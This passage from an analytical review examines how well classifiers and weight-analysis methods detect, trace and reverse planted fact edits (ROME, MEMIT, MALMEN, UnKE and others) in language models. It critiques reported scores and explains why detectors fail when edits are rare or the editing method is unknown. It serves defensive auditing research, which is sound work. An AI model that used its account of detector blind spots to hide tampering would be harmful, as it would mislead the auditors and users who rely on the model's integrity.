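Ten examples were enough to detect ROME edits in GPT-J on zsRE, with an F1 of 94.5%. ROME raises the planted answer's probability so much that the classifier needs little more than a threshold, and a few examples can show roughly where to set it. For MEMIT in GPT-2 XL on zsRE, ten examples gave an F1 of 61.5%, but the accuracy of 51.2% shows that the classifier had learned almost nothing. The classifier for MALMEN in GPT-J on CounterFact flagged nearly everything, which gave it a higher F1 of 66.0% but an accuracy of only 51.3%.

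Most of the improvement comes within the first 50 or so examples. The researchers say that more data after that does not help detect edits made by MEND or MALMEN. But for MEND edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, detection accuracy rose from about 60% with 100 examples to 65% with 150. Scores also vary by a few points as the training set grows, so the particular examples chosen seem to matter.

Even ten training examples must be labelled, and Youssef and colleagues give the need for a labelled training set as one reason why edit detection is of limited practical use. The examples can instead be made by editing another copy of the model, but the classifier then has to work on a model it was not trained on.

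### What else differs between edited and unedited answers

The control on the unaltered models cannot rule out that a classifier relies on differences between planted and ordinary answers, because a model gives the planted answers only after editing. For example, if many edits in the training set planted the answer "Berlin", a classifier could learn to flag "Berlin".

The researchers tested this in GPT-J by pairing each edited test fact with an unedited fact that has the same answer. For example, they might pair the planted claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin with the true fact that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT edits, F1 fell from 77.9% to 72.8% on CounterFact and from 88.7% to 71.3% on zsRE. Recall on zsRE stayed at 91.1%, so the drop there came from false alarms. These figures imply that the classifier flagged about 64% of the unedited facts, compared with about 13% in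 the ordinary test. Much of the original zsRE score therefore seems to depend on the answer itself or something associated with it. An auditor should expect many false alarms on genuine facts that share an answer with an edit.

Edited and unedited facts may also differ in how confident the model is about them. The researchers kept an edit only if its new answer ranked first, but they describe no similar filter for the unedited facts. Before editing, GPT-J answered 26.1% of a set of unrelated zsRE questions correctly, and GPT-2 XL answered 22.3%. If the unedited test facts were similar, the classifier mostly had to tell planted answers from poor guesses. It would have a harder time telling planted answers from genuine facts that the model knows well, which are the facts an auditor would least want it to flag.

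Both models are also old, though ROME still works on newer ones. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 99.1% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 99.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The locality scores, which measure how well unrelated answers survive an edit, were only about 42% in both. Such widespread side effects could make unedited answers look edited, so the detection scores for ROME edits in GPT-J may not carry over to newer models.

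### Sorting edits by type

Li and colleagues did test newer models, though with other editing methods and a harder task, since their classifiers had to choose among six labels instead of two. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-13B-chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-2 XL. The researchers chose three editing methods that can insert whole sentences and do not need a factual subject:

- FT-M fine-tunes one feed-forward layer on the new answers.
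- UnKE rewrites one layer so that it produces the new text.
- GRACE is one of the add-on methods that fall outside tampering. It stores edits in a codebook between layers, and its results help to interpret the others.

The dataset has 1,432 prompts, and 1,157 of them received edits. Li and colleagues used 70% for training. That is about 1,000 examples, roughly eight times as many as in the experiment above. They kept failed edits in the data because an attacker's edits would sometimes fail too. The F1 scores appear to be averages over the six labels. If so, a classifier that always chose the most common label would score about 0.06, so 0.8 is a stronger result here than it would be with two labels.

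| Classifier | Input | Average F1 over 12 settings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Last-layer hidden state | 0.82 | 0.77–0.85 |
| AdaBoost | Last-layer hidden state | 0.58 | 0.50–0.65 |
| BERT, text only | Prompt and answer | 0.78 | 0.72–0.82 |

AdaBoost's low scores may reflect how Li and colleagues set it up. They left its decision trees at their default settings. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, a tree by default keeps splitting until it labels the whole training set correctly, so AdaBoost has no mistakes to reweight and stops after one tree. But this cannot fully explain the low scores, because AdaBoost scored between 0.71 and 0.79 when they repeated the test with rephrased prompts. They give no reason for the improvement. Logistic regression hardly changed, at 0.79 to 0.85, and is the safer choice on this evidence.

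### Topic or trace of an edit

The third classifier in the table uses BERT, an older language model from Google that turns text into vectors. It has no access to the edited model's hidden states or probabilities, yet on average it comes within 0.05 of logistic regression and beats it in three of the 12 settings. This is possible because the types of edit differ in subject matter. A prompt about the position Cadwalader Evans held probably comes from a fact update, and a question about whether a certain group of people may wear pink probably comes from a biased edit.

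BERT's input also includes the answer, which contains the planted statement when an edit succeeds, so some of its score could come from the effects of edits. The settings in which editing failed help to test this. After UnKE edits, GPT-2 XL gave the planted answer to 1.4% of the prompts, the same share as before editing. In Llama-2-13B the share rose only from 1.2% to 2.1%. BERT, the text-only classifier, still scored 0.72 and 0.78 in these settings, and logistic regression scored 0.81 and 0.82.

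Li and colleagues conclude that even failed edits leave traces in a model, which could reveal what an attacker was trying to do. This is possible for UnKE, which does change the weights, but people who looked at the answers and their probabilities saw little sign of its edits. In each setting, two raters judged 20 correct predictions from a classifier that used both text and probabilities. A total of 20 would mean full agreement. The ratings totaled 16 to 18 for FT-M and GRACE, but only 4.5 for UnKE in Llama-2-13B and 6 in GPT-2 XL.

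The GRACE results are harder to explain by traces. GRACE's codebook acts only when a prompt's internal representation is close to one it has stored. Otherwise, the hidden states are identical to those of the unedited model, so there is no trace to find. On rephrased prompts, the models gave the planted answer only 2.8% to 4.4% of the time, which suggests that the codebook rarely acted. Logistic regression still scored between 0.79 and 0.84. On the original prompts, where at least 98% of GRACE edits worked, it scored between 0.78 and 0.83. The classifier scored almost the same whether or not the edits took effect, so most of its score must come from the prompts.

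A test on unedited models supports this reading. Li and colleagues applied their trained classifiers to these models, for which "unedited" is always the right label. The average recall of logistic regression over the six labels was between 0.003 and 0.096. Since only one label could be right, this implies that it labelled between about 2% and 58% of the answers correctly and assigned a type of edit to the rest. The correct share was below 30% in 11 of the 12 cases.

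The text-only classifier had some success in telling edited answers from unedited ones, although topic alone should not be enough because the dataset includes unedited prompts on the same kinds of subject. "Unedited" was still the hardest label to assign correctly. In a test set of about 430, the classifier labelled on average about 34 edited answers as unedited and about 24 unedited answers as edited. It was therefore 87% accurate at telling whether an answer came from an edit, compared with 81% for calling everything edited. One possible reason for its success is that many of the unedited prompts came from a different dataset than the harmful edits and may differ from them in style.

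The researchers do not report training and testing the same logistic regression on the same prompts in each model before editing, which would show how much of the 0.82 is due to topic. *Has this Fact been Edited?* reports such a control, and its near-chance result is a good reason to trust the ROME scores more, although they come from older models and a simpler task.

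## Do the classifiers work on unseen models, datasets and editing methods?

An auditor rarely has a list of the edits in a suspect model, so the classifier has to learn from edits made in another copy of the base model. But the suspect model may have different weights from that copy, and whoever tampered with it may have edited a different kind of fact or used a different editing method.

Papers use the term "cross-domain" for more than one of these differences. *Has this Fact been Edited?* uses it for training on one edited model and testing on a fine-tuned version of the same base model. Li and colleagues use it for training on edits made with one method and testing on edits made with another. A good cross-domain score in one paper is therefore not evidence that the classifier would do well on the other paper's test.

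### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

*Has this Fact been Edited?* trained classifiers on edited copies of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, then tested them on edited copies of GPT-JT and GPT-2 XL LIMA. These are public versions of the same two models, fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they have the same architecture but different weights. No fact appeared in both the training and test sets. The tests covered ROME, MEMIT and MALMEN edits but not MEND edits.

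The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for classifiers that use both hidden states and output probabilities. The in-domain column repeats the earlier scores on the base models. The last column shows scores when both the dataset and the model change, a test discussed below.

| Method | Test model | Test dataset | In-domain, base model | New model | New model and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
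| ROME | GPT-JT | zsRE | 98.0 | 91.1 | 82.7 |
| ROME | GPT-JT | CounterFact | 90.7 | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL LIMA | zsRE | 96.6 | 95.0 | 84.5 |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL LIMA | CounterFact | 92.7 | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-JT | zsRE | 88.7 | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| MEMIT | GPT-JT | CounterFact | 77.9 | 79.1 | 76.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL LIMA | zsRE | 74.2 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL LIMA | CounterFact | 74.5 | 77.2 | 72.7 |
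| MALMEN | GPT-JT | zsRE | 76.0 | 75.9 | 63.7 |
| MALMEN | GPT-JT | CounterFact | 62.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 |
| MALMEN | GPT-2 XL LIMA | zsRE | 70.4 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| MALMEN | GPT-2 XL LIMA | CounterFact | 67.7 | 71.8 | 6.8 |

When only the model changes, six of the twelve scores fall and six rise, and the average barely changes. The largest drops are for GPT-JT on zsRE, at 6.9 points for ROME and 9.3 for MEMIT. The paper concludes that the method is highly practical because an auditor can train a classifier on the original model and use it to test fine-tuned versions.

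That conclusion is less secure for two reasons. First, the researchers edited GPT-JT and GPT-2 XL LIMA after both models were public, so no fine-tuning took place between the edit and the test. An attacker could instead edit a base model that other people then fine-tune, which might weaken the trace or remove the edit. The researchers did not test that case, which is probably harder.

The comparison with the in-domain scores is also hard to interpret, because those scores come from the base models. A classifier should not normally do better on a model it was not trained on, but the probability-based classifier for MALMEN on zsRE had an accuracy of about 69% on GPT-2 XL and about 80% on the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL LIMA. The edits in the fine-tuned model may have been easier to detect. Training and testing a second classifier on the fine-tuned model would separate the difficulty of its edits from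 the effect of transfer, but the paper reports no such test.

The F1 scores also don't show which kind of error increased. For ROME in GPT-JT on zsRE, recall fell only slightly, from 97.4% to 95.5%, but precision fell from 98.6% to 87.1%. On a balanced test set, this means the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to about 14%. With MEMIT, F1 fell mainly because the classifier missed more edits, with recall falling from 89.8% to 75.0%.

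### Fine-tuning can shift the probabilities by itself

As in the in-domain experiment, the researchers ran a control with unedited models. They trained a classifier on the base model, using the same two sets of facts, and tested it on the fine-tuned model. With no edits to learn from, the classifier should flag about half of each set.

Given output probabilities from GPT-2 XL LIMA on zsRE, the classifier flagged 93.0% of the facts labelled as edited, with a precision of 50.6%, which implies that it also flagged about 91% of the other facts. Its F1 was 65.6%, close to the 66.7% it would have scored by flagging everything. On GPT-JT, the same kind of classifier caught none of the facts labelled as edited and probably flagged nothing. Fine-tuning had moved the probabilities so far that almost every answer fell on one side of the boundary the classifier had learned on the base model.

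Real detectors also did worse under this shift. The probability-based classifier for ROME edits on zsRE had an F1 of 92.3% in GPT-2 XL but 73.4% in the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL LIMA. It still detected 86.9% of the edits, but its false-positive rate rose from about 5% to about 50%. The F1 of the classifier that used only hidden states hardly changed, from 96.1% in GPT-2 XL to 95.4% in GPT-2 XL LIMA.

On ROME edits from zsRE in GPT-JT, the hidden-state classifier wrongly flagged almost no unedited facts but missed about a quarter of the edits. The probability-based classifier missed about 15% of the edits and wrongly flagged about 15% of the unedited facts. Their F1 scores were 85.1% and 84.7%, and a classifier that used both kinds of feature reached 91.1%. Auditors testing a fine-tuned model therefore have good reason to use both, although adding hidden states lowered some in-domain scores.

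The probability-based classifiers transferred much better on CounterFact, where the one for ROME scored 91.6% on GPT-JT and 90.0% on GPT-2 XL LIMA. This is likely because zsRE prompts are questions, while CounterFact prompts are statements to complete. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions, so it may change the next-token probabilities after a question more than those in the middle of a sentence.

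An auditor can check for this problem without labels. If most of a model's facts are probably genuine but a classifier flags nine out of ten answers, its decision boundary is almost certainly in the wrong place.

### A different dataset

In the last column of the table, the training facts come from one dataset and the test facts from the other. The researchers still tested on the fine-tuned models, so the "New model" column is the right comparison. Changing the dataset lowered every score.

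For ROME, classifiers transferred better from zsRE to CounterFact than in the other direction. Those trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact lost 2.9 points in GPT-JT and 0.8 in GPT-2 XL LIMA, while those trained on CounterFact and tested on zsRE lost 8.4 and 10.5 points. For MEMIT, the losses were between 1.0 and 6.0 points. All eight scores for ROME and MEMIT remain above 66.7%, so these classifiers have learned something common to both datasets.

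MALMEN did much worse. With CounterFact as the test set, F1 fell to 25.9% in GPT-JT and 6.8% in GPT-2 XL LIMA. To find out how few edits an F1 of 6.8% represents, let *r* be the share of edited facts that the classifier flags and *f* the share of unedited facts that it flags. On a balanced test set,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f), so r = F1(1 + f) / (2 − F1)

The largest possible value of *f* is 1, which gives r = 0.136/1.932, so the classifier detected at most about 7.0% of the edits. It would reach that limit only if it flagged every unedited fact as edited. If it flagged edited facts at least as often as unedited ones, it detected about 3.5% of the edits. For GPT-JT, the same calculation gives at most 30%, and between 15% and 17% under the same condition.

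*Has this Fact been Edited?* reports generally good transfer, except from zsRE to CounterFact with MALMEN, and suggests that MALMEN's changes are subtle and specific to the dataset. The CounterFact edits may also have been weaker. In the base models, 878 and 832 of 1,000 MALMEN edits on zsRE worked on a reworded prompt, but only 297 and 127 did on CounterFact. Even the CounterFact edits that worked may have raised the planted answer's probability too little to cross a decision boundary learned from zsRE. If so, moving the boundary could catch some of the missed edits, but an auditor would need labelled edits similar to CounterFact's to know where to put it.

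In the other direction, MALMEN's F1 scores were 63.7% and 62.1%, which are harder to interpret. On a balanced set, an F1 of 63.7% could come from a classifier with 73% accuracy and no false positives, or from one with 47% accuracy that flags nearly everything. The paper reports only F1 for this experiment, so even the better MALMEN scores are not clear evidence of transfer.

### A different editing method

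*Has this Fact been Edited?* assumes that the auditor knows which editing method was used, although an attacker has no reason to disclose it, and leaves transfer between methods to future work. ROME and MEMIT both write to middle feed-forward layers, so a classifier trained on one might detect the other. However, MEMIT raises the planted answer's probability less than ROME does, so a classifier that relies on the higher probabilities from ROME edits could miss many MEMIT edits.

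Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier on GPT-2 XL, and it detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. They conclude that such detectors need training for each editing method and do not generalise well to unseen ones, but they give no transfer scores in their discussion.

Li and colleagues did measure transfer and reached a more favourable conclusion. They again used FT-M, UnKE and GRACE, and the classifiers still had to sort answers into "unedited" and five types of edit. They tested their best classifier for each kind of input: logistic regression on the last-layer hidden state, and a classifier that combined BERT's encoding of the prompt and answer with the 20 largest log probabilities for each output token.

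The table gives average F1 over the four models, with the range in brackets. The two classifiers averaged 0.82 and 0.80 when tested on the editing method they were trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Hidden states | Text and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | GRACE | 0.33 (0.17–0.42) | 0.41 (0.08–0.55) |
| FT-M | UnKE | 0.35 (0.20–0.46) | 0.53 (0.36–0.68) |
| GRACE | FT-M | 0.53 (0.34–0.72) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) |
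| GRACE | UnKE | 0.69 (0.60–0.80) | 0.76 (0.75–0.79) |
| UnKE | FT-M | 0.50 (0.07–0.77) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) |
| UnKE | GRACE | 0.63 (0.48–0.82) | 0.73 (0.66–0.80) |

Choosing among the six labels at random would give an F1 of about 0.16. Most transfers score well above that, but some do not. Logistic regression scored 0.165 on GRACE edits in Llama-2-13B after training on FT-M, and 0.072 on FT-M edits in Qwen2.5-7B after training on UnKE.

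### How much does the 60% threshold show?

Li and colleagues say their classifiers generalise well to edits from unknown sources. They base this on how often a classifier kept more than 60% of its original score, which happened in 24 of 36 cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 32 for Llama-2-13B, 25 for Qwen2.5-7B and 30 for GPT-2 XL.

The threshold is so low that a classifier that scored 0.84 on the editing method it was trained on passes with 0.51 on another. The 36 cases come from six transfers, each with two classifiers and three measures (precision, recall and F1), so they are not 36 separate tests. A classifier can pass on one measure while failing on the others. For example, logistic regression trained on FT-M had an average precision of 0.794 on GRACE edits in Llama-2-13B, which counts as a success, but its recall was 0.234 and its F1 was 0.165, which is near random.

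Judged by F1 alone, the hidden-state classifier passed in 12 of 24 transfers, and the classifier that used text and probabilities passed in 22 of 24. Most of the apparent success therefore comes from the classifier whose input includes the prompt.

Few of these transfers bear directly on tampering, because GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and only FT-M and UnKE alter them. Almost no UnKE edits worked in Llama-2-13B or GPT-2 XL, which leaves Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where they worked for about 40% of the prompts. On these two models, the hidden-state classifier scored 0.44 and 0.28 when trained on FT-M and tested on UnKE, and 0.53 and 0.07 in the other direction. These scores do not justify the claim that it generalises well. The classifier with text and probabilities did much better, scoring 0.59 and 0.68 in the first direction and 0.80 and 0.76 in the second.

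### Why the text classifier transfers

The prompts are the same for every editing method, and their topics help to identify the type of edit. A classifier that relies on topic will therefore seem to transfer well between methods even if it has learned nothing about the traces of editing. On Llama-2-13B, logistic regression trained on UnKE edits scored 0.82 on GRACE edits, as high as it scored on UnKE edits and as high as a classifier trained on GRACE edits. UnKE had planted its answer for only 2.1% of the prompts, so the classifier had seen very few successful edits, and its score on GRACE is hard to explain unless it relied on topic.

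The tests on unedited models are another check. A classifier that relies on traces of editing should label these models' answers "unedited", while one that relies on topic will often assign a type of edit. The next table shows results for the text-and-probability classifier trained on FT-M. The first column of percentages is calculated from the average precision and recall that Li and colleagues report.

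| Model | Correct on the unedited model | F1 on GRACE edits | F1 on UnKE edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 XL | 74% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The better the classifier recognised unedited models, the worse it transferred on average to other editing methods. When the researchers trained it on GRACE or UnKE, it transferred with F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.80, but it labelled only 11% to 25% of the unedited models' answers correctly and wrongly flagged the rest as edited. This is what one would expect if the transfer scores depend on the prompts.

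In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier trained on FT-M seems to have learned a real trace of editing, probably the model's confidence. Li and colleagues list the token probabilities of nine misclassified answers from this model, three for each editing method. Of the 18 probabilities for each method, 17 are above 0.9 for FT-M, 15 for UnKE and 2 for GRACE. Nine errors are not a representative sample, but they are consistent with the classifier's scores. A classifier that had learned to associate edits with high confidence would label nearly all GRACE answers "unedited", which would give an F1 close to the observed 0.08. It would do better on UnKE.

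Logistic regression trained on FT-M transferred poorly and labelled at most about 16% of the unedited models' answers correctly. FT-M changes a whole layer's weights, which may shift the hidden states for every prompt, edited or not. If so, the classifier's boundaries would fit only the model it was trained on.

The "unedited" label matters most to an auditor, but it transferred worst between editing methods. Its average F1 across the cross-method tests was 0.34 for hidden states and 0.56 for text and probabilities. Labelling every answer "unedited" would give an F1 of about 0.32. With hidden states, the label for fact updates transferred best, with an F1 of 0.69, perhaps because its prompts are questions about named people and things, unlike most of the other prompts.

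### Newer models and other model families

The cross-model and cross-dataset scores come from GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and one fine-tuned version of each. Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. Mao and colleagues edited Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models in 2026 to study how planted facts affect reasoning, but their detection results are for GPT-2 XL. Li and colleagues tested newer models, but they trained and tested each classifier on versions of the same model.

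A hidden-state classifier trained on GPT-J can't run directly on a model from an unrelated family such as GPT-2 XL, because it takes 4,096 numbers as input and GPT-2 XL's hidden states have 1,600. Even when two families use vectors of the same length, the individual numbers have different meanings because the models were trained separately. Output probabilities can be sorted by size and compared across any two models, so a probability-based classifier could at least run on another family. But fine-tuning alone caused such a classifier to flag half of the unedited facts in GPT-2 XL LIMA, and a change of family would probably shift the probabilities further.

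An auditor therefore needs to know which base model a suspect came from and have a copy to edit.

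## What do the scores mean when edits are rare or their location is unknown?

*Has this Fact been Edited?* calculates all its scores on test sets in which half the answers come from edits. Edited facts may be far rarer in a suspect model. The researchers consider 1,000 edits realistic for an attack, but Youssef and colleagues cite experiments in which inserting one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 increased the model's bias in most other categories. One edit may therefore be enough for an attacker, and an auditor would have to find it among the model's genuine facts, perhaps without knowing which subject to check.

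### From balanced tests to rare edits

Let *r* be a detector's recall, *f* its false-positive rate and π the share of queried facts that come from edits. The detector correctly flags a share πr of all the facts and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f, so the proportion of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The paper does not report *f*, but on a balanced test set it follows from the precision *P*:

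f = r(1 − P)/P

For ROME edits in GPT-J on zsRE, precision is 98.6% and recall is 97.4%, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.974 × 0.014 / 0.986, or about 1.4%. If one queried fact in 1,000 comes from an edit, the proportion of alarms that are right is

0.001 × 0.974 / (0.001 × 0.974 + 0.999 × 0.0138) = 6.6%

About 14 out of 15 alarms would be false, even though the same detector has an F1 of 98.0% on the balanced test. The next table shows the same calculation for other GPT-J detectors that use both hidden states and probabilities.

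| Edits | False-positive rate | Alarms that are right if 1 fact in 10 is an edit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, zsRE | 1.4% | 89% | 42% | 6.6% |
| ROME, CounterFact | 8.7% | 54% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 13% | 44% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 20% | 29% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| MALMEN, CounterFact | 38% | 15% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

A detector can still save work when most of its alarms are false. Suppose an auditor queries 10,000 facts, of which ten are ROME edits like those in zsRE. The detector would flag nearly all ten edits and about 138 genuine facts, and the auditor could check these fewer than 150 answers against an encyclopedia in a day or two. With the MALMEN detector, the auditor would have to check about 3,800 genuine facts to find six of the ten edits.

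The false-positive rates are uncertain. The 1.4% for ROME comes from about 11 false alarms among 813 unedited facts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.4%. If one fact in 1,000 were edited, between about 4% and 13% of alarms would be correct.

### Why F1 can favour the wrong detector

F1 on a balanced set gives no extra weight to false alarms, which matter most when edits are rare. *Has this Fact been Edited?* tested several classifiers for detecting ROME edits to GPT-JT. On zsRE, the classifier that used both hidden states and probabilities had a higher F1 than the one that used only hidden states (91.1% against 85.1%), but lower precision (87.1% against 99.8%). If one fact in 1,000 were edited, about 0.7% of the first classifier's alarms would be correct, compared with about 33% of the second's. The 33% figure is very rough because the 99.8% precision probably reflects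 a single false alarm.

An auditor can make a detector stricter by raising the score at which it flags an answer. A logistic regression trained on balanced data assumes that edits are as common as genuine facts. If only one answer in 1,000 is edited, the auditor can correct for this by subtracting ln 999, or about 6.9, from the score *s*. The detector then flags an answer only if its uncorrected probability of an edit was at least 99.9%. A classifier trained on 126 examples can't estimate such extreme probabilities reliably.

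Checking a stricter detector also takes far more data. If one fact in 1,000 has been edited, the false-positive rate must be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, an auditor would need to test about 3,000 unedited facts and get no false alarms. The paper's largest test set for an edited model had 815 unedited facts.

### What makes false alarms more likely

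The false-positive rate also depends on which unedited facts the auditor queries. For MEMIT edits in GPT-J, testing on unedited facts with the same answers as the edits raised the rate from about 13% to 64% on zsRE and from about 20% to 27% on CounterFact. If one fact in 1,000 were edited, only about 0.14% of the zsRE alarms would be correct at the 64% rate. For MALMEN edits on zsRE, recall also fell from 75.3% to 57.9%.

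A real audit list could easily contain many such pairs. An auditor who suspects that someone has planted false claims about Berlin would query many facts whose answer is Berlin, and most of those facts would be genuine. The false-positive rate measured in the ordinary test would then be lower than the rate in the audit.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the text-only BERT classifier assigned a type of edit to many unedited answers. They also tested a version that added summary statistics of the token probabilities and one that added the whole sequence. The table gives average results on a test set with about 347 edited and 83 unedited prompts.

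| Input | Edited answers labelled "unedited" | Unedited answers labelled as some type of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 34 (10%) | 24 (29%) |
| Text and summary statistics | 18 (5%) | 27 (33%) |
| Text and all probabilities | 13 (4%) | 31 (37%) |

Adding probabilities reduced the number of missed edits but increased the false-positive rate, which does more harm than good when edits are rare. Li and colleagues suggest that false positives increased because editing had also affected the model's answers to unedited prompts. The training data may also have contributed. About 81% of the examples were edits, so choosing some type of edit would usually have been right when the evidence was unclear.

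False alarms were even more common on unedited models. The researchers tested two classifiers on these models, each trained on three editing methods in four models. In 20 of these 24 cases, the reported averages imply that the classifier assigned an edit type to more than 70% of the unedited model's answers.

On average, the classifier with text and probabilities wrongly flagged about 69% of answers from clean models, compared with 37% of unedited answers from edited models. The two rates cover different prompts. The test on clean models included the prompts that had received edits in the other models, and a classifier that relies on topic would flag those even without an edit. The comparison still shows that a false-positive rate measured on the unedited answers of an edited model can greatly underestimate the rate on a clean model.

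### From many flags to a verdict on the model

An auditor who mainly wants to know whether a model has been altered does not need every flag to be right. It may be enough to show that there are more flags than a clean model would produce. If each of *n* genuine facts independently has a probability *f* of causing a false alarm, the number of alarms *X* in a clean model follows a binomial distribution,

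P(X = k) = C(n, k) f^k (1 − f)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* facts out of *n*. The mean is nf, and the standard deviation is the square root of nf(1 − f).

With 1,000 facts and the 1.4% rate for ROME, the auditor should expect 14 alarms in a clean model, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Fewer than 1% of clean models would produce 24 or more, so the auditor could treat 24 or more alarms as evidence of tampering. The next table shows how often that rule would catch an edited model.

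| Edits among the 1,000 queried facts | Expected alarms | Chance of at least 24 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | under 1% |
| 1 | 15 | under 2% |
| 10 | 24 | about 50% |
| 15 | 28 | about 90% |
| 20 | 33 | over 99% |

Counting therefore works when many of the listed facts have been edited but is almost useless when only one has. It also requires a good detector. For MALMEN on CounterFact, where the false-positive rate is 38% and recall is 62%, about 230 of the 1,000 facts would have to be edited for an equally strict rule to have a 90% chance of detecting the tampering. Counting is better suited to detecting unlearning, which should affect most questions on a subject.

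The rule also requires knowing the false-positive rate for the model being tested. If the true rate were 2.4%, which is compatible with the 11 false alarms in 813 facts, a clean model would produce 24 alarms on average and the auditor would wrongly flag more than half of clean models. Fine-tuning raised the false-positive rate of a probability-based ROME detector from about 5% to about 50%, and at that rate every clean model would fail. Querying more facts makes this problem worse, because the expected number of alarms grows faster than the random variation the rule allows for.

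The binomial formula also assumes that false alarms are independent, but genuine facts that share an answer with an edit tend to cause false alarms together. Facts on the same topic or with the same wording may do so too. If false alarms always came in pairs, the standard deviation would rise from 3.7 to 5.3, and a clean model would exceed 23 alarms more often than the formula predicts.

An auditor could try to measure the rate on the suspect model by comparing a list of facts that an attacker might want to change with a list of facts that nobody has a reason to change. More alarms on the first list would suggest tampering, even if the classifier flagged too many answers in general. But the lists would have to match in topic, wording, answers and how well the model knows the facts, because any of these can change the false-positive rate.

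### What if there is no list to check?

All these methods need edits to train on and a list of facts to test. Youssef and colleagues regard the need for training edits as a practical weakness. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, by several of the same researchers, calls it "highly impractical" to assume that an auditor has a set of potentially edited facts.

Lacking a list of facts to check is a more serious problem than lacking training edits, which an auditor can make in another copy of the base model. A very long list would not solve the problem. Running the ROME detector on all of the roughly 272,000 questions in zsRE would produce about 3,800 false alarms in a clean model, and an edit to a fact outside the list would still go unnoticed.

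*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* avoids the list by examining the altered weights directly. The researchers assume the auditor has all the edited model's weights but no copy of the original matrix, and does not know the prompt or any part of the planted fact. They mainly tested ROME and a variant, r-ROME, with one edit in each copy of a model.

### Reading the planted answer from the weights

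Their tracing method, EditScope, trains a model to name the planted answer when given an edited matrix. It works as follows.

1. The auditor makes several hundred known edits, each in a fresh copy of the base model, and saves the edited matrix and the planted answer. The researchers used 600 edits for training.
2. The model receives five new tokens with random vectors as its input. This input is the same for every edit, so it contains no information about the fact.
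3. The auditor puts one of the edited matrices into the model and trains other weights in a single layer to make the planted answer more probable. The edited matrix itself stays unchanged. Training repeats this with all the saved matrices.
4. The auditor puts the suspect matrix into the trained model and reads its output.

Since the input never changes, any difference in the output must come from the inserted matrix. The output matched the planted answer for 99.4% of ROME edits from CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, 97.6% in GPT-J, 96.5% in Llama-3-8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. These test edits used the same 20 relations as the training edits, such as a person's employer or native language. On 11 other relations, accuracy ranged from 87.5% in Qwen2.5 to 99.7% in GPT-2 XL.

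The researchers attribute these results to overfitting, in which an edit makes the planted answer far too prominent. This is consistent with ROME, which optimises until the planted answer is extremely probable. However, the researchers do not say that they kept the planted answers in the test set separate from those in training, and CounterFact has only 749 different answers. An answer that never appears in training may be harder to recover.

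EditScope also returns only the answer, so an auditor who gets "Berlin" still does not know what the model now wrongly locates there. The researchers trained a separate classifier to predict the relation from the edited matrix. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 57% in GPT-J and 27% in Llama-3-8B, compared with under 4% for guessing. The answer and the predicted relation together greatly shorten the list of possible edits. But the remaining facts all have the same answer, and the fact-level detector for MEMIT produced most of its false alarms on facts that shared an answer.

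EditScope therefore doesn't need a list of facts, but it still needs training edits, and more of them than the simple classifiers, which used 63.

### Undoing an edit without knowing what it says

The reversal method needs no training. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where σ₁ is the largest of the weights σ and the rest follow in descending order. This is the singular value decomposition. ROME's update is also a rank-one matrix. If the update is large enough, the first term of the edited matrix will be almost the same as the update, and deleting that term will remove the edit.

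This is nearly what happens in GPT-2 XL. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between rows, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The highest similarity between the update and the first term was 0.98 on average. In GPT-J it was 0.77, and the second term also resembled the update. In Llama-3-8B the edit was spread over several terms, with no similarity above 0.37.

The researchers then deleted the first *k* terms and counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the original model's. The table gives the best result for each model and method, along with EditScope's accuracy. All results are for single edits.

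| Method | Model | Planted answer identified | Edits reversed | Terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 14 |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 10 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 74.4% | 1 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 71.0% | 1 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
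| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

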